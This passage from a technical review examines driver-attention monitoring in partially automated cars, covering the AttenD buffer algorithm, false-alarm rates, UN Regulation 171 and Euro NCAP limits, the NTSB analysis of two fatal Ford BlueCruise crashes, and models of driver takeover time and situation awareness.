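|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 s | Screen | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 s |
| 1.2 to 1.3 s | Road, before refilling starts | 0.8 s |
| 1.3 to 1.7 s | Road | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 s |
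| 1.7 to 2.9 s | Screen | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 s |

The buffer reaches zero just as the second glance ends, while a two-second limit on single glances never triggers. If the driver had looked at a mirror instead, each glance would have reduced the buffer by only 0.2 seconds.

Because of the delay, looking back and forth for a long time can also empty the buffer. If a driver alternates between 0.9 seconds on a screen and 0.9 seconds on the road, the buffer loses 0.1 seconds in each cycle and runs out at the end of the twelfth glance at the screen, after about 21 seconds. The Chalmers drivers split their time roughly equally between the road and elsewhere when they were looking back and forth.

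However, AttenD uses no information about the traffic, so a look at a billboard inside the 90° circle refills the buffer as quickly as a look at a braking van. A driver who looks far to the side for approaching cars at a junction drains the buffer.

Kircher and colleagues tested AttenD with seven people, who each drove a specially equipped Saab for about a month. For the first ten days the system only recorded when it would have warned the driver, and for the next three weeks it vibrated the seat as a warning. The drivers covered 4,350 kilometres on average, with 564 warnings each, or about one every 8 kilometres. The researchers saw no sign that drivers looked back at the road sooner or more after a real warning than after a silent one. They did not run statistical tests because there were so few drivers, and they note that averages could hide a reduction in the most extreme glances.

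They also compared AttenD with percent road centre, the share of gaze that falls within 8° of a driver's most common gaze direction. Percent road centre was about 70 per cent when AttenD classed drivers as fully attentive, and lowest around the time the buffer ran out. This agreement supports AttenD only modestly, since both measures use the same eye-tracking data. The researchers note that there is no generally accepted standard for what counts as distraction.

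Miller and colleagues made their own standard by having two researchers rate ten-second clips on a four-point scale, from "not distracted" to "very distracted". The two agreed on 91 per cent of the clips they both rated. An early buffer algorithm based partly on AttenD often mistook attentive drivers for inattentive ones at low speeds, where people have more reason to look around. The team then made the effect of each glance depend on the car's speed. The two researchers based their ratings partly on how long drivers looked away, so an algorithm that also measures this could match the ratings well without being equally good at detecting danger.

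### Checking whether the driver has looked at what matters

Kircher and Ahlström later proposed a different standard, called minimum required attention. A driver meets it by checking the places that matter in the current situation often enough, whatever else she looks at in between. She can read a billboard between adequate checks and still count as attentive, but she counts as inattentive if she turns across a cycle lane without checking it, even if she has watched the road ahead without a break.

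Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher (2022) add parts of this theory to AttenD in *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*. Their algorithm, AttenD2.0, has several buffers and takes the situation into account. Suppose one buffer covers the road ahead and another covers a mirror the driver must check before changing lanes. A driver who has spent the last five seconds watching the van ahead would have a full buffer for the road and an empty one for the mirror, but the original AttenD would class her as fully attentive.

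The weak point of this approach is the list of requirements. Someone has to decide which places matter at each kind of junction and how often a driver should check them. The car also has to recognise the situation correctly. If its sensors miss a side road, it will not require the driver to look there.

A more detailed version keeps a record for each road user. The system marks a vehicle as seen when the driver's gaze lands on it, then gradually lowers its confidence that she still knows what the vehicle is doing. Suppose this confidence starts at 1 and halves every two seconds. A van she looked at one second ago would have a value of 0.71, a car she saw in the mirror four seconds ago 0.25, and a motorcycle she has never looked at 0. The system could then warn her about the motorcycle but not about the van. Confidence should fall more slowly for a parked lorry than for a cyclist in traffic,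 because the lorry is more predictable.

Current gaze estimates are a poor basis for such records. In the motorway example, the van and the lorry beyond it are in almost the same direction, so an estimate with a 6° error could not show which one the driver looked at. Combining many frames helps only if the errors vary from frame to frame, but sunglasses or a badly placed camera can shift every estimate in the same direction.

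Requiring a direct look at every relevant road user would also be too strict. In an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, drivers fixated within 2° of relevant road users more often than of irrelevant ones (72.8 against 27.8 per cent). If these are shares of the road users in each group, the drivers never looked directly at about a quarter of the relevant ones. They may have noticed many of those in peripheral vision, but a camera cannot detect that.

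### Using a gaze prediction model as the standard

A gaze prediction model could replace the written list of requirements. The car would run the model on the road video to get a map of where drivers usually look, then compare the map with the driver's measured gaze over the last few seconds. If she kept looking where the map gives a low probability, or never looked where it gives a high one, the system would class her as inattentive. Unlike AttenD, this system could require her to look at a pedestrian near the kerb.

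However, the comparison would reproduce the recorded drivers' habits, including the bad ones. Suppose that a hidden side road at a junction should get 30 per cent of a driver's fixations, but the model predicts only 5 per cent because most of the recorded drivers neglected it. If fixations are independent, a driver who follows the model's map has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, chance of making ten fixations without looking at the side road, so this omission would not trigger a warning. If the map showed the proper 30 per cent, the chance would be 0.7¹⁰, or 3 per cent, and the omission would stand out. Training the model only on attentive people, as Baee and colleagues tried to do, would remove some of this neglect, but not the mistakes that attentive people commonly make.

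Detecting inattention by comparing a driver's gaze with a model's predictions is still a proposal. The published scores for SCOUT, DiffAttn, LLada and MEDIRL do not measure how well this comparison would separate inattentive drivers from attentive ones. Miller and colleagues mention detecting inattention as a departure from a model of attentive driving, but their own algorithms do not predict gaze.

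A direct test would need video of the road and the driver, with periods of inattention that reviewers had identified from more than gaze. Researchers could then compare the model's warnings with those from AttenD and a fixed map. If the fixed map did just as well, predicting gaze from the scene would have added nothing.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms when inattention is rare. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 95 per cent of inattentive moments (its sensitivity) and 95 per cent of attentive ones (its specificity), and the driver is inattentive 2 per cent of the time. In 10,000 assessments, she is inattentive in 200, and the detector identifies 190 of them. She is attentive in the other 9,800, and it raises a false alarm in 490. Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28 per cent, are correct.

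The next table keeps sensitivity at 95 per cent and changes the other two figures.

| Time inattentive | Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 2% | 99% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 20% | 95% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 50% | 95% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The last row describes a test set with equal numbers of attentive and inattentive examples. A detector that looks excellent in such a test could annoy drivers on the road. If it assessed a driver every ten seconds, and the driver was inattentive 2 per cent of the time, it would give about 18 false alarms and 7 correct ones an hour. Miller and colleagues warn that drivers may start to ignore an inaccurate system.

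Designers can make the system wait for two positive assessments in a row before sounding an alarm. If the errors were independent and each lapse lasted through both assessments, this would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 28 to 88 per cent and lower sensitivity to about 90 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a reflection on a driver's glasses can cause the same error repeatedly. Waiting also delays the warning, which matters if the van ahead is already braking.

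### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

All of these rules can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Unusually concentrated gaze may be a sign of such distraction. Kircher and colleagues describe a rule by Victor that flags possible mental distraction when more than 92 per cent of fixations fall within 10° of the road centre. They also cite a simulator study in which drivers with no other task had values above 90 per cent, which leaves little margin between normal and distracted driving. On real roads, the normal figure was 70 to 80 per cent.

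Researchers have also looked for signs of distraction in how gaze changes over time. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* (2022) uses changes in the timing of drivers' glances at the dashboard, and tests the method on the road and in a simulator. For *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Driver Cognitive Distraction Detection*, 42 people played a question-and-answer game in a driving simulator, and neural networks classified stretches of data as short as half a second. In both studies the researchers gave participants a mental task, so they knew when to expect distraction. When a driver supervising the car starts to daydream, no task marks the beginning, and her gaze may change in other ways.

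It is unclear how much danger a mental task adds. According to Monk and colleagues, experiments consistently find that conversation slows drivers' reactions to hazards, but large naturalistic studies have not linked it to more crashes or near-crashes. One explanation is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving a larger gap to the car ahead or pausing the conversation when driving gets difficult. A Level 2 system controls the speed and the gap, so a driver using one may compensate less. Studies of manual driving could therefore underestimate the danger of mental distraction for drivers using Level 2 systems.

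Monk's team also had 32 people drive on public roads while talking to Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant. Two of the five researchers work for Google. The mental load was similar to that of a hands-free phone call, and fell between the loads of following on-screen route guidance and doing a demanding memory task. Glances away from the road averaged well under two seconds, so a monitor that relied on glance length would have detected little inattention during any of these tasks, including the memory task.

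### Differences between groups of drivers

A system's average accuracy can hide much worse results for some drivers. The clearest recent figures are for drowsiness, which cameras usually judge from closed eyes, yawns and nodding rather than from gaze direction. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, from the EU-funded project ALFIE, describes the project's audit of six detectors on about 2,000 images, half of them of drowsy drivers. The researchers used F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100. For every detector, the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups, as annotators perceived them, was 27 to 42 points. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the worst served.

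One detector missed 31 per cent of drowsy women and 15 per cent of drowsy men, a difference hidden by its overall accuracy. Most versions of the detectors also did worse on people with glasses. The two detectors with the smallest average gaps between groups performed close to random guessing, so a small gap does not mean that a detector works well.

These numbers do not carry over directly to gaze estimation. But gaze estimation also depends on a clear view of the eyes, and its studies cover a narrow range of people. UD-FSG, for example, includes no women. To get good eye tracking in the AttenD field test, the researchers looked for drivers without glasses, heavy mascara or beards.

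A small drop in accuracy can cause many more false alarms. If all drivers were inattentive 2 per cent of the time, and reflections reduced specificity from 95 to 90 per cent for those with glasses, drivers with glasses would get twice as many false alarms as other drivers. Only 16 per cent of their alarms would be correct, compared with 28 per cent for everyone else.

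## Checking driver monitoring against rules and crash investigations

A carmaker has to turn its method of detecting inattention into fixed limits, such as how many seconds a driver can look away before a warning sounds. Regulators and safety raters restrict the carmaker's choice of limits. Crash investigators can compare those limits with what a monitoring system recorded in the last seconds before an impact.

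### How soon a car must warn its driver

The main international rule for Level 2 cars is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In countries that apply it, authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale. The original version has been in force since September 2024.

The regulation requires a car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Drivers count as visually disengaged when they look away from every area that matters to the driving task at that moment. The manufacturer lists these areas and states when each one matters, so a door mirror could count before a lane change but not on an empty straight road. The dashboard and instrument panel never count. The list resembles Kircher and Ahlström's minimum required attention, but it covers only where drivers may look, not what they have to check.

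Suppose a driver at 120 km/h looks down at the centre screen and does not look up again. The car must prompt her to look at the road within five seconds. Within three more seconds it must strengthen the warning with sound or vibration, and within another five it must warn her to take control. If she still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop no later than 18 seconds after she looked down, by which time it has travelled 600 metres. Manufacturers can set earlier times for any of these steps.

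The European Union also requires a distraction warning system that monitors the driver's gaze, whether or not automation is on. This rule has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In March 2026 the EU decided to support a UN regulation on the same kind of system (*Council Decision (EU) 2026/563*, 2026), and UNECE's vehicle forum adopted it that month (*WP.29*, 2026).

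Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers, sets stricter limits, but only for carmakers that want a top rating. The table compares the NTSB's summary of Euro NCAP's October 2025 test protocol with Regulation 171 and with BlueCruise, the Ford system involved in two fatal crashes in 2024.

| | UN Regulation 171, original version | Euro NCAP, for a top rating | BlueCruise in the crash cars |
|---|---|---|---|
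| Where the driver may look | Areas the manufacturer lists, never the dashboard | Road ahead | Windscreen |
| One long look away | Warning within 5 seconds, above 10 km/h | Warning after 3 seconds | Warning after 5 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Manufacturer must respond, but chooses how | Warning after a total of 10 seconds in 30 | No warning |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | At least 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks | 0.2 seconds |
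| Warning steps | Request to look up; stronger warning 3 seconds later; order to take control 5 seconds after that; stop begins within 10 seconds of the stronger warning | Visual and audible alert | Visual alert, usually with a chime; continuous sound and vibration; braking to 10 km/h or a stop |

Ford's five seconds and 0.2 seconds match the most lenient values the UN regulation allows. BlueCruise had no response to repeated short looks. The regulation requires one but leaves the details to the manufacturer, so one manufacturer could warn after three short looks and another after ten.

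Euro NCAP also tests whether a system detects phone use. None of these limits depends on the traffic, so a look at the screen counts the same on an empty road as behind a braking van.

### The vote on hands-free driving

The original Regulation 171 requires the car to ask for hands on the wheel within five seconds of the driver letting go, or within ten if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are still on the task. The regulation leaves the sections on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres started by the car largely blank, for later amendments to fill. UNECE calls each major set of amendments a series.

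The latest, the 02 series, covers manoeuvres the car starts by itself away from motorways or while the driver's hands are off the wheel. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), it also strengthens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, says in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a car could overtake without asking the driver to confirm. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it on other roads, including city streets.

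*Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that UNECE's members adopted the 02 series in June 2026. Such amendments need only a qualified majority of the countries voting, according to the Council of the EU, so one country cannot block them.

A separate proposal, UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), dated 22 May, would extend hands-free driving under the earlier 01 series. It covers speeds of up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a barrier between directions and no crossings or junctions at road level. The car would have to prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least seven seconds before such a road ended. It could not start a manoeuvre if the driver had been disengaged for more than two seconds. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent the proposal forward for a vote in November 2026.

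One argument for the amendments is that carmakers already have these functions and common rules are better than none. Regulation 171 describes itself as filling a regulatory gap, and describes driver assistance as adding comfort and reducing workload. The amendments also bring closer monitoring and more data on crashes. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China's representative asked in January 2026 for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series adds uses and does not correct safety faults in the last one, and the working party's chair added that safety data would be welcome.

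Norway's representative had asked a similar question. He welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but objected that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. In May, Norway also asked what safety benefit the "highway-like road" would bring. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA raises a related concern that drivers may mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones.

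ETSC objects that the rules rely on the driver's eyes, because a driver can look ahead while thinking about something else. People also tend to supervise a system less attentively the more capable it is. The introduction to Regulation 171 also acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess mental disengagement and that better systems may lead drivers to supervise less. ETSC and the regulation therefore disagree less about how drivers behave than about whether warnings can compensate for that behaviour.

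The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars from model years 2013 to 2019, which found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. This counts against claims that Level 2 driving improves safety, but it does not show that the systems cause harm. The cars are also too old to represent current hands-free systems.

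A manoeuvre started by the car also changes where the driver needs to look. Under Regulation 171, the car should give at least three seconds' notice where possible. In that time, a supervising driver has to notice the message, work out what the car is about to do and check the correct mirror. A driver who chose to change lanes would already know which mirror to check.

### San Antonio: looking mostly at the screen

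At 9.48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Ford was in hands-free mode, travelling at 120 km/h in a 113 km/h zone. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died.

Lamps lit the road, traffic was light, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had avoided it by changing lanes. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment, which may be why the car had stopped there. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver. He was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station, and said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

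BlueCruise warned the driver with a chime and a message 29 seconds before the crash, and again at 8 seconds. Each warning meant that he had looked away from the road continuously for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. The car kept a detailed record of his gaze only for the last five seconds. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the AttenD algorithm, assuming its two-second buffer was full at the start.

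| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze | Duration | AttenD buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 0 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |

The driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds before the crash. An earlier passage of the NTSB's report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but his six looks add up to five seconds only if the one-second figure is used. BlueCruise rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because each look at the road restarted its count of the time he spent looking away.

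The NTSB also estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This includes all of the long look away that led to the first warning, most of which happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. Counting only the part within the last 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds, plus any short looks away that the car did not record.

### Philadelphia: recorded as watching the road

Eight days later, at 3.16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on a motorway in Philadelphia and pushed it into a broken-down Toyota Prius. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of the Prius, and both died. The Mach-E was travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h, and again neither the driver nor the car braked.

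The monitoring system warned this driver once, 26 seconds before the crash, and recorded her eyes as back on the road three seconds later. Throughout the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone. When investigators tested another Mach-E, its system could not distinguish between a driver watching the road and one looking at a phone held in their line of sight.

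The NTSB never examined the driver's phone, so it describes her phone use as likely rather than certain. It estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and says cannabis may have worsened her impairment. BlueCruise monitors drivers only for distraction, not for drunkenness or drowsiness.

Her speed also cut the time she had to react. Because of the curve and slope of the road, the Elantra would have been in view for about five seconds at her speed, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of her had swerved around the Elantra shortly before and may have hidden it for part of that time.

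In San Antonio, the system measured the driver's gaze well enough to show the problem, but its rule for judging attention was too lenient. In Philadelphia, the measurement itself was probably wrong, so no rule applied to it could have worked. Comparing the measured gaze with a gaze prediction model would not have helped either, because such models favour the road straight ahead, which is where the system recorded the driver as looking.

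### Ford's explanation

Ford told investigators that it would not expect the emergency braking of that generation of cars to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed. The car's radar and camera could not identify the object as a real hazard with enough confidence. Its adaptive cruise control also ignores stationary vehicles above 105 km/h. Ford said it chose this limit because at long range the system is more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily, which could endanger the traffic behind. It also said it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

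This makes the driver's eyes the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car at motorway speed. Drivers can hardly be expected to know that, because the owner's manual does not specifically mention the 105 km/h limit.

### Which limits would have produced a warning in time

At the San Antonio car's speed, a driver who took two seconds to respond and then braked as hard as possible would need about four seconds' warning to stop short of the Honda. The next table shows when each limit would have produced its last warning, assuming that BlueCruise's own warnings came after five seconds of looking away.

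| Limit | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds in one look (UN Regulation 171 and BlueCruise) | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| 3 seconds in one look (Euro NCAP) | 10 s before impact | 28 s before impact |
| Total of 10 seconds in 30 (Euro NCAP) | Probably by 1.6 s before impact | None in the last 5 s |
| AttenD's two-second buffer | Emptied by 2.3 s before impact | Not emptied in the last 5 s |

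The 10-second total is the hardest to apply, because two unbroken seconds of watching the road restart it. In San Antonio, the last record the car transmitted, six seconds before impact, probably marks the end of the second warning. If so, the driver had looked away for about seven seconds by then, and he was looking at the screen again within one second, so the total would not have restarted. It would have reached 10 seconds no later than 1.6 seconds before impact, too late for him to stop, though he might have swerved or braked a little. If the second warning came after eight seconds of looking away instead of five, the total would have reached 10 about six seconds before impact, in time for him to stop.

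AttenD's buffer would probably have run out sooner than the table shows. The driver had only just looked up, so the buffer was unlikely to be full five seconds before the crash. If he had watched the road for no more than one second, it would have emptied at least 4.1 seconds before impact, which is just enough.

However, BlueCruise's actual warning in San Antonio was already early enough. Eight seconds before impact, the Ford was about 270 metres from the Honda, which was in plain view. A three-second limit would have brought the warning forward by only two seconds. The driver needed a reason to keep watching the road after he looked up, and a warning that continued until he had watched for two full seconds would have given him one. Regulation 171 allows manufacturers to require a longer look before a warning ends, but does not oblige them to.

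In Philadelphia, none of the time limits would have triggered a warning as the driver approached the Elantra. Euro NCAP's phone-detection test is the only requirement discussed here that addresses what she was probably doing. Even a correct warning might not have been enough, given how much alcohol she had drunk.

The speed rules in UN Regulation 171 might have helped more than its gaze rules. The Mach-E lets drivers set a cruising speed up to 32 km/h above the detected limit. The regulation forbids such a standing offset and requires the car to lower its maximum speed when it detects a lower limit. That reduction would have depended on the car reading the roadworks signs, because its map still showed the ordinary limit of 89 km/h.

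### What drivers do after a warning

Both drivers responded to their warnings as the system required, by looking towards the road. The San Antonio driver looked back at the screen within a few seconds. The NTSB infers from the Philadelphia driver's likely phone use that she was trying to avoid further warnings, and attributes her behaviour partly to relying too much on the automation. It does not know how often she had used BlueCruise, so we cannot tell from her case whether drivers learn to avoid warnings over time.

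A driver can therefore do what is needed to end a warning without becoming more attentive. This would fit the field test of AttenD, in which warnings had no visible effect on drivers' gaze. To judge a system, carmakers would need to measure how long drivers watch the road after a warning and whether they respond to hazards sooner, as well as how quickly they end the warning.

Drivers also tend to become more disengaged from driving as they get used to a system, as IIHS found with Volvo's Pilot Assist. The NTSB cites several other studies of real driving in which people handled phones and screens more with Level 2 systems on than when driving manually.

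Regulators can add a penalty to the warnings. Regulation 171 requires the car to block further assistance for the rest of the trip after prolonged disengagement, at least when the car has had to begin stopping itself more than once. Neither Ford driver was close to triggering this. A stricter rule could switch the system off after two warnings within a minute, which would have applied to the San Antonio driver 8 seconds before the crash. But switching off suddenly would have given him control while he was not watching the road, so the system would have had to wait until he was.

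False alarms also limit how strict the penalty can be. A system that gives 18 false alarms an hour, the rate calculated earlier, would soon lock out attentive drivers too.

### What the United States requires

US federal rules do not require Level 2 cars to monitor the driver's gaze. NHTSA's two-second guideline for in-car displays does not apply to monitoring systems. NHTSA has continued to research these systems and presented some early results in November 2025. Congress also gave the Department of Transportation until November 2024 to require technology against drunk driving in new cars, but the department missed that deadline.

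Manufacturers must report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash, but they can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla, whose cars send crash data automatically, filed 2,439 reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford filed 35. These counts reflect how manufacturers collect data as well as how often their cars crash, so they are a poor basis for comparing the safety of different monitoring systems.

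A new standard for automatic emergency braking will apply to most new cars from September 2029. These cars must avoid a stationary car at speeds up to 100 km/h, by day and night, and must at least start braking at speeds up to 145 km/h. In an example close to the San Antonio crash, the NTSB calculated that braking from the distance needed to pass the 100 km/h test would cut a car's speed at impact from 119 to 63 km/h, even if the driver never looked up. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

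The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, and that Ford's monitoring did not effectively prevent visual distraction. It recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short looks away from the road add up, distinguish looks at the road from looks at objects between the driver and the road, and time their warnings to keep looks away as short as possible. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with a Level 2 system. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers can currently turn it off, and to limit how far the car can exceed the speed limit.

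The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record the state of the automation, the warnings given and any faults, which would make crashes like these easier to study. The main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash and only the last two seconds before the Philadelphia crash. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data. Since 2024, the EU has required all new passenger cars to record the state of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash. A 30-second gaze record would have shown how long the San Antonio driver watched the road after each warning.

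## Judging whether a driver can take over safely

To take over safely, a driver must look back at the road, work out what the traffic is doing, choose a response and carry it out. Most inattention warnings end once she looks back at the road, even though she may not yet be ready to take over. Researchers judge takeovers by how soon the driver acts (takeover time) and how well she then controls the car (takeover quality).

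### Takeover time and takeover quality

*Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) draws on a review of 83 articles about takeovers. The studies generally timed a takeover from the event that made it necessary to the driver's first clear action, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent or turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees. They had no common definition of takeover quality, but typically measured it by the hardest braking or steering and the shortest time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which it is closing.

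The table shows some of the effects the review found.

| Change | Takeover time | Control after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| More time before the hazard | Longer | Gentler braking and steering, fewer crashes |
| More practice at taking over | Shorter | Fewer crashes |
| Handheld task instead of a mounted one | Longer | Smaller margins to other vehicles and the lane edge |
| Task without a handheld device instead of no task | Same or slightly longer | Sharper steering, more crashes |
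| Denser traffic | Longer | Harder braking and steering, smaller margins |

Takeover time alone can be a misleading measure of safety. Drivers with more time before a hazard act later but crash less often. Drivers using a mounted screen act almost as quickly as those with no other task, but they crash more often.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating drivers' ability to take over from their motivation, since a driver who takes six seconds in an easy situation may see no reason to hurry.

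Conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions come from the extreme cases. They add that the analysis did not cover takeover quality. Wang and Zhou cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car that gave drivers only the average takeover time would leave many of them too little time.

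*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* covered 51 studies and found that takeover requests cut takeover time by 65 per cent and head-up displays by 15 per cent. It also found shorter times in heavier traffic, whereas McDonald's review found longer ones. Both effects are plausible, because traffic makes a situation more urgent but also gives the driver more to check before acting.

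Louw (2017) concludes in *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* that acting early may matter more for safety than acting quickly. For example, a driver who takes three seconds to respond to a request that comes eight seconds before a collision still has five seconds left when she acts. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds has only 1.5 seconds left if the request comes three seconds before the collision.

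### Rebuilding awareness after looking back

Drivers can act before they know what is around them. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving*, describe how this knowledge grows after a warning. In simplified notation, their model from Delft University of Technology is

*S*(*t*) = *A* · *R* · (1 − exp[−*B* · *R* · *t*])

*S* is the driver's situation awareness, *t* is the time since the warning, and *A* and *B* are constants fitted to data. *R* is the driver's maximum visual effort divided by the effort the scene requires. Awareness rises quickly at first and then levels off. A busier scene has a smaller *R*, so awareness rises more slowly and levels off at a lower value.

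The team checked the shape of the curve using an experiment in which 34 people watched animated videos of automated driving lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each video, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. The next table gives the average error in the number of cars, calculated from the team's fitted curves.

| Viewing time | Four cars nearby | Six cars nearby |
|---|---|---|
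| 1 second | 13% | 18% |
| 3 seconds | 4% | 13% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 9% |
| 20 seconds | 2% | 7% |

With four cars, people made 90 per cent of their eventual improvement within 2.8 seconds. With six cars, this took 7 seconds.

These results support the general shape of the curve better than the formula. In the formula, *R* affects the speed of the rise and the final level equally, but the measured rise was 2.5 times slower with six cars, while people still counted almost as accurately in the end (93 per cent against 98). Each curve also has three adjustable numbers and only six points to fit, and Lu and colleagues say a different type of curve might fit better.

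Drivers would probably need more time than this in a real takeover. Participants knew that they would have to report the cars' positions, and they did not have to put down a phone or control a car. Counting cars is also easier than knowing which of them is about to change lanes.

### Looming and the time left to brake

A driver does not need a complete picture of the traffic to brake for an obstacle ahead. As she approaches a stopped car, it takes up more and more of her view. This growth is called looming, and researchers usually measure it relative to the object's current size. A car of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *w*/*d*. If the gap closes at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *wv*/*d*². Dividing the rate by the angle gives

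looming = *v* / *d* = 1 / time to collision

The driver can therefore sense how urgent the situation is without knowing the distance, the speed or the width of the car.

Suppose she is travelling at 33 m/s (119 km/h) towards a stopped car 1.8 metres wide.

| Distance | Time to collision | Apparent width | Looming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 m | 10 s | 0.3° | 0.10 per second |
| 150 m | 4.5 s | 0.7° | 0.22 per second |
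| 78 m | 2.4 s | 1.3° | 0.42 per second |

A driver travelling at 33 m/s who brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs 33² / (2 × 7), or 78 metres, to stop. If she notices a stationary car 150 metres ahead, she must start braking within 72 metres, or 2.2 seconds. If she starts half a second later than that, she hits the car at about 55 km/h.

The time available to the driver also depends on how hard she brakes. At 4 m/s² she would need 136 metres to stop, so she would have to start braking within 0.4 seconds. A takeover time of one second would be safe if she braked hard, but too long if she braked this gently.

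According to the Delft curve for six cars, her count of the surrounding traffic would still be off by about 14 per cent after 2.2 seconds. She would probably know that the car ahead had stopped, but might not know whether the next lane was free, so braking would be safer than swerving.

McDonald and colleagues model the start of braking as a build-up of evidence. Let *E* be the evidence so far and *ε* the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming she expected. Then

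d*E*/d*t* = *kε* − *M* + random noise

The driver brakes when *E* reaches 1. The best-fitting values were 7.7 for *k* and −0.3 for *M*. If the driver in the example expects no looming and looks up at 150 metres, evidence builds at 7.7 × 0.22 + 0.3, or about 2 per second, so she brakes after half a second. If she expects most of the looming, so that *ε* is only 0.05, she brakes after about 1.5 seconds.

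Because *M* is negative, the simulated driver would brake after about 3.3 seconds even with no unexpected looming. That may suit an experiment in which something always went wrong, but a model of everyday supervision would need a different value of *M*.

The data came from a driving simulator in which 64 people followed other vehicles closely with a Level 2 system on. On each drive, the lead vehicle either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Half of the participants received a takeover request. Takeovers without a request were typically slower and left smaller margins, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel and concentrate, and they describe the result as a best case for failures without a warning. They left out the 11 drives that ended in a crash, so the comparison of takeover quality excludes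 the worst takeovers.

### Predicting the outcome from gaze

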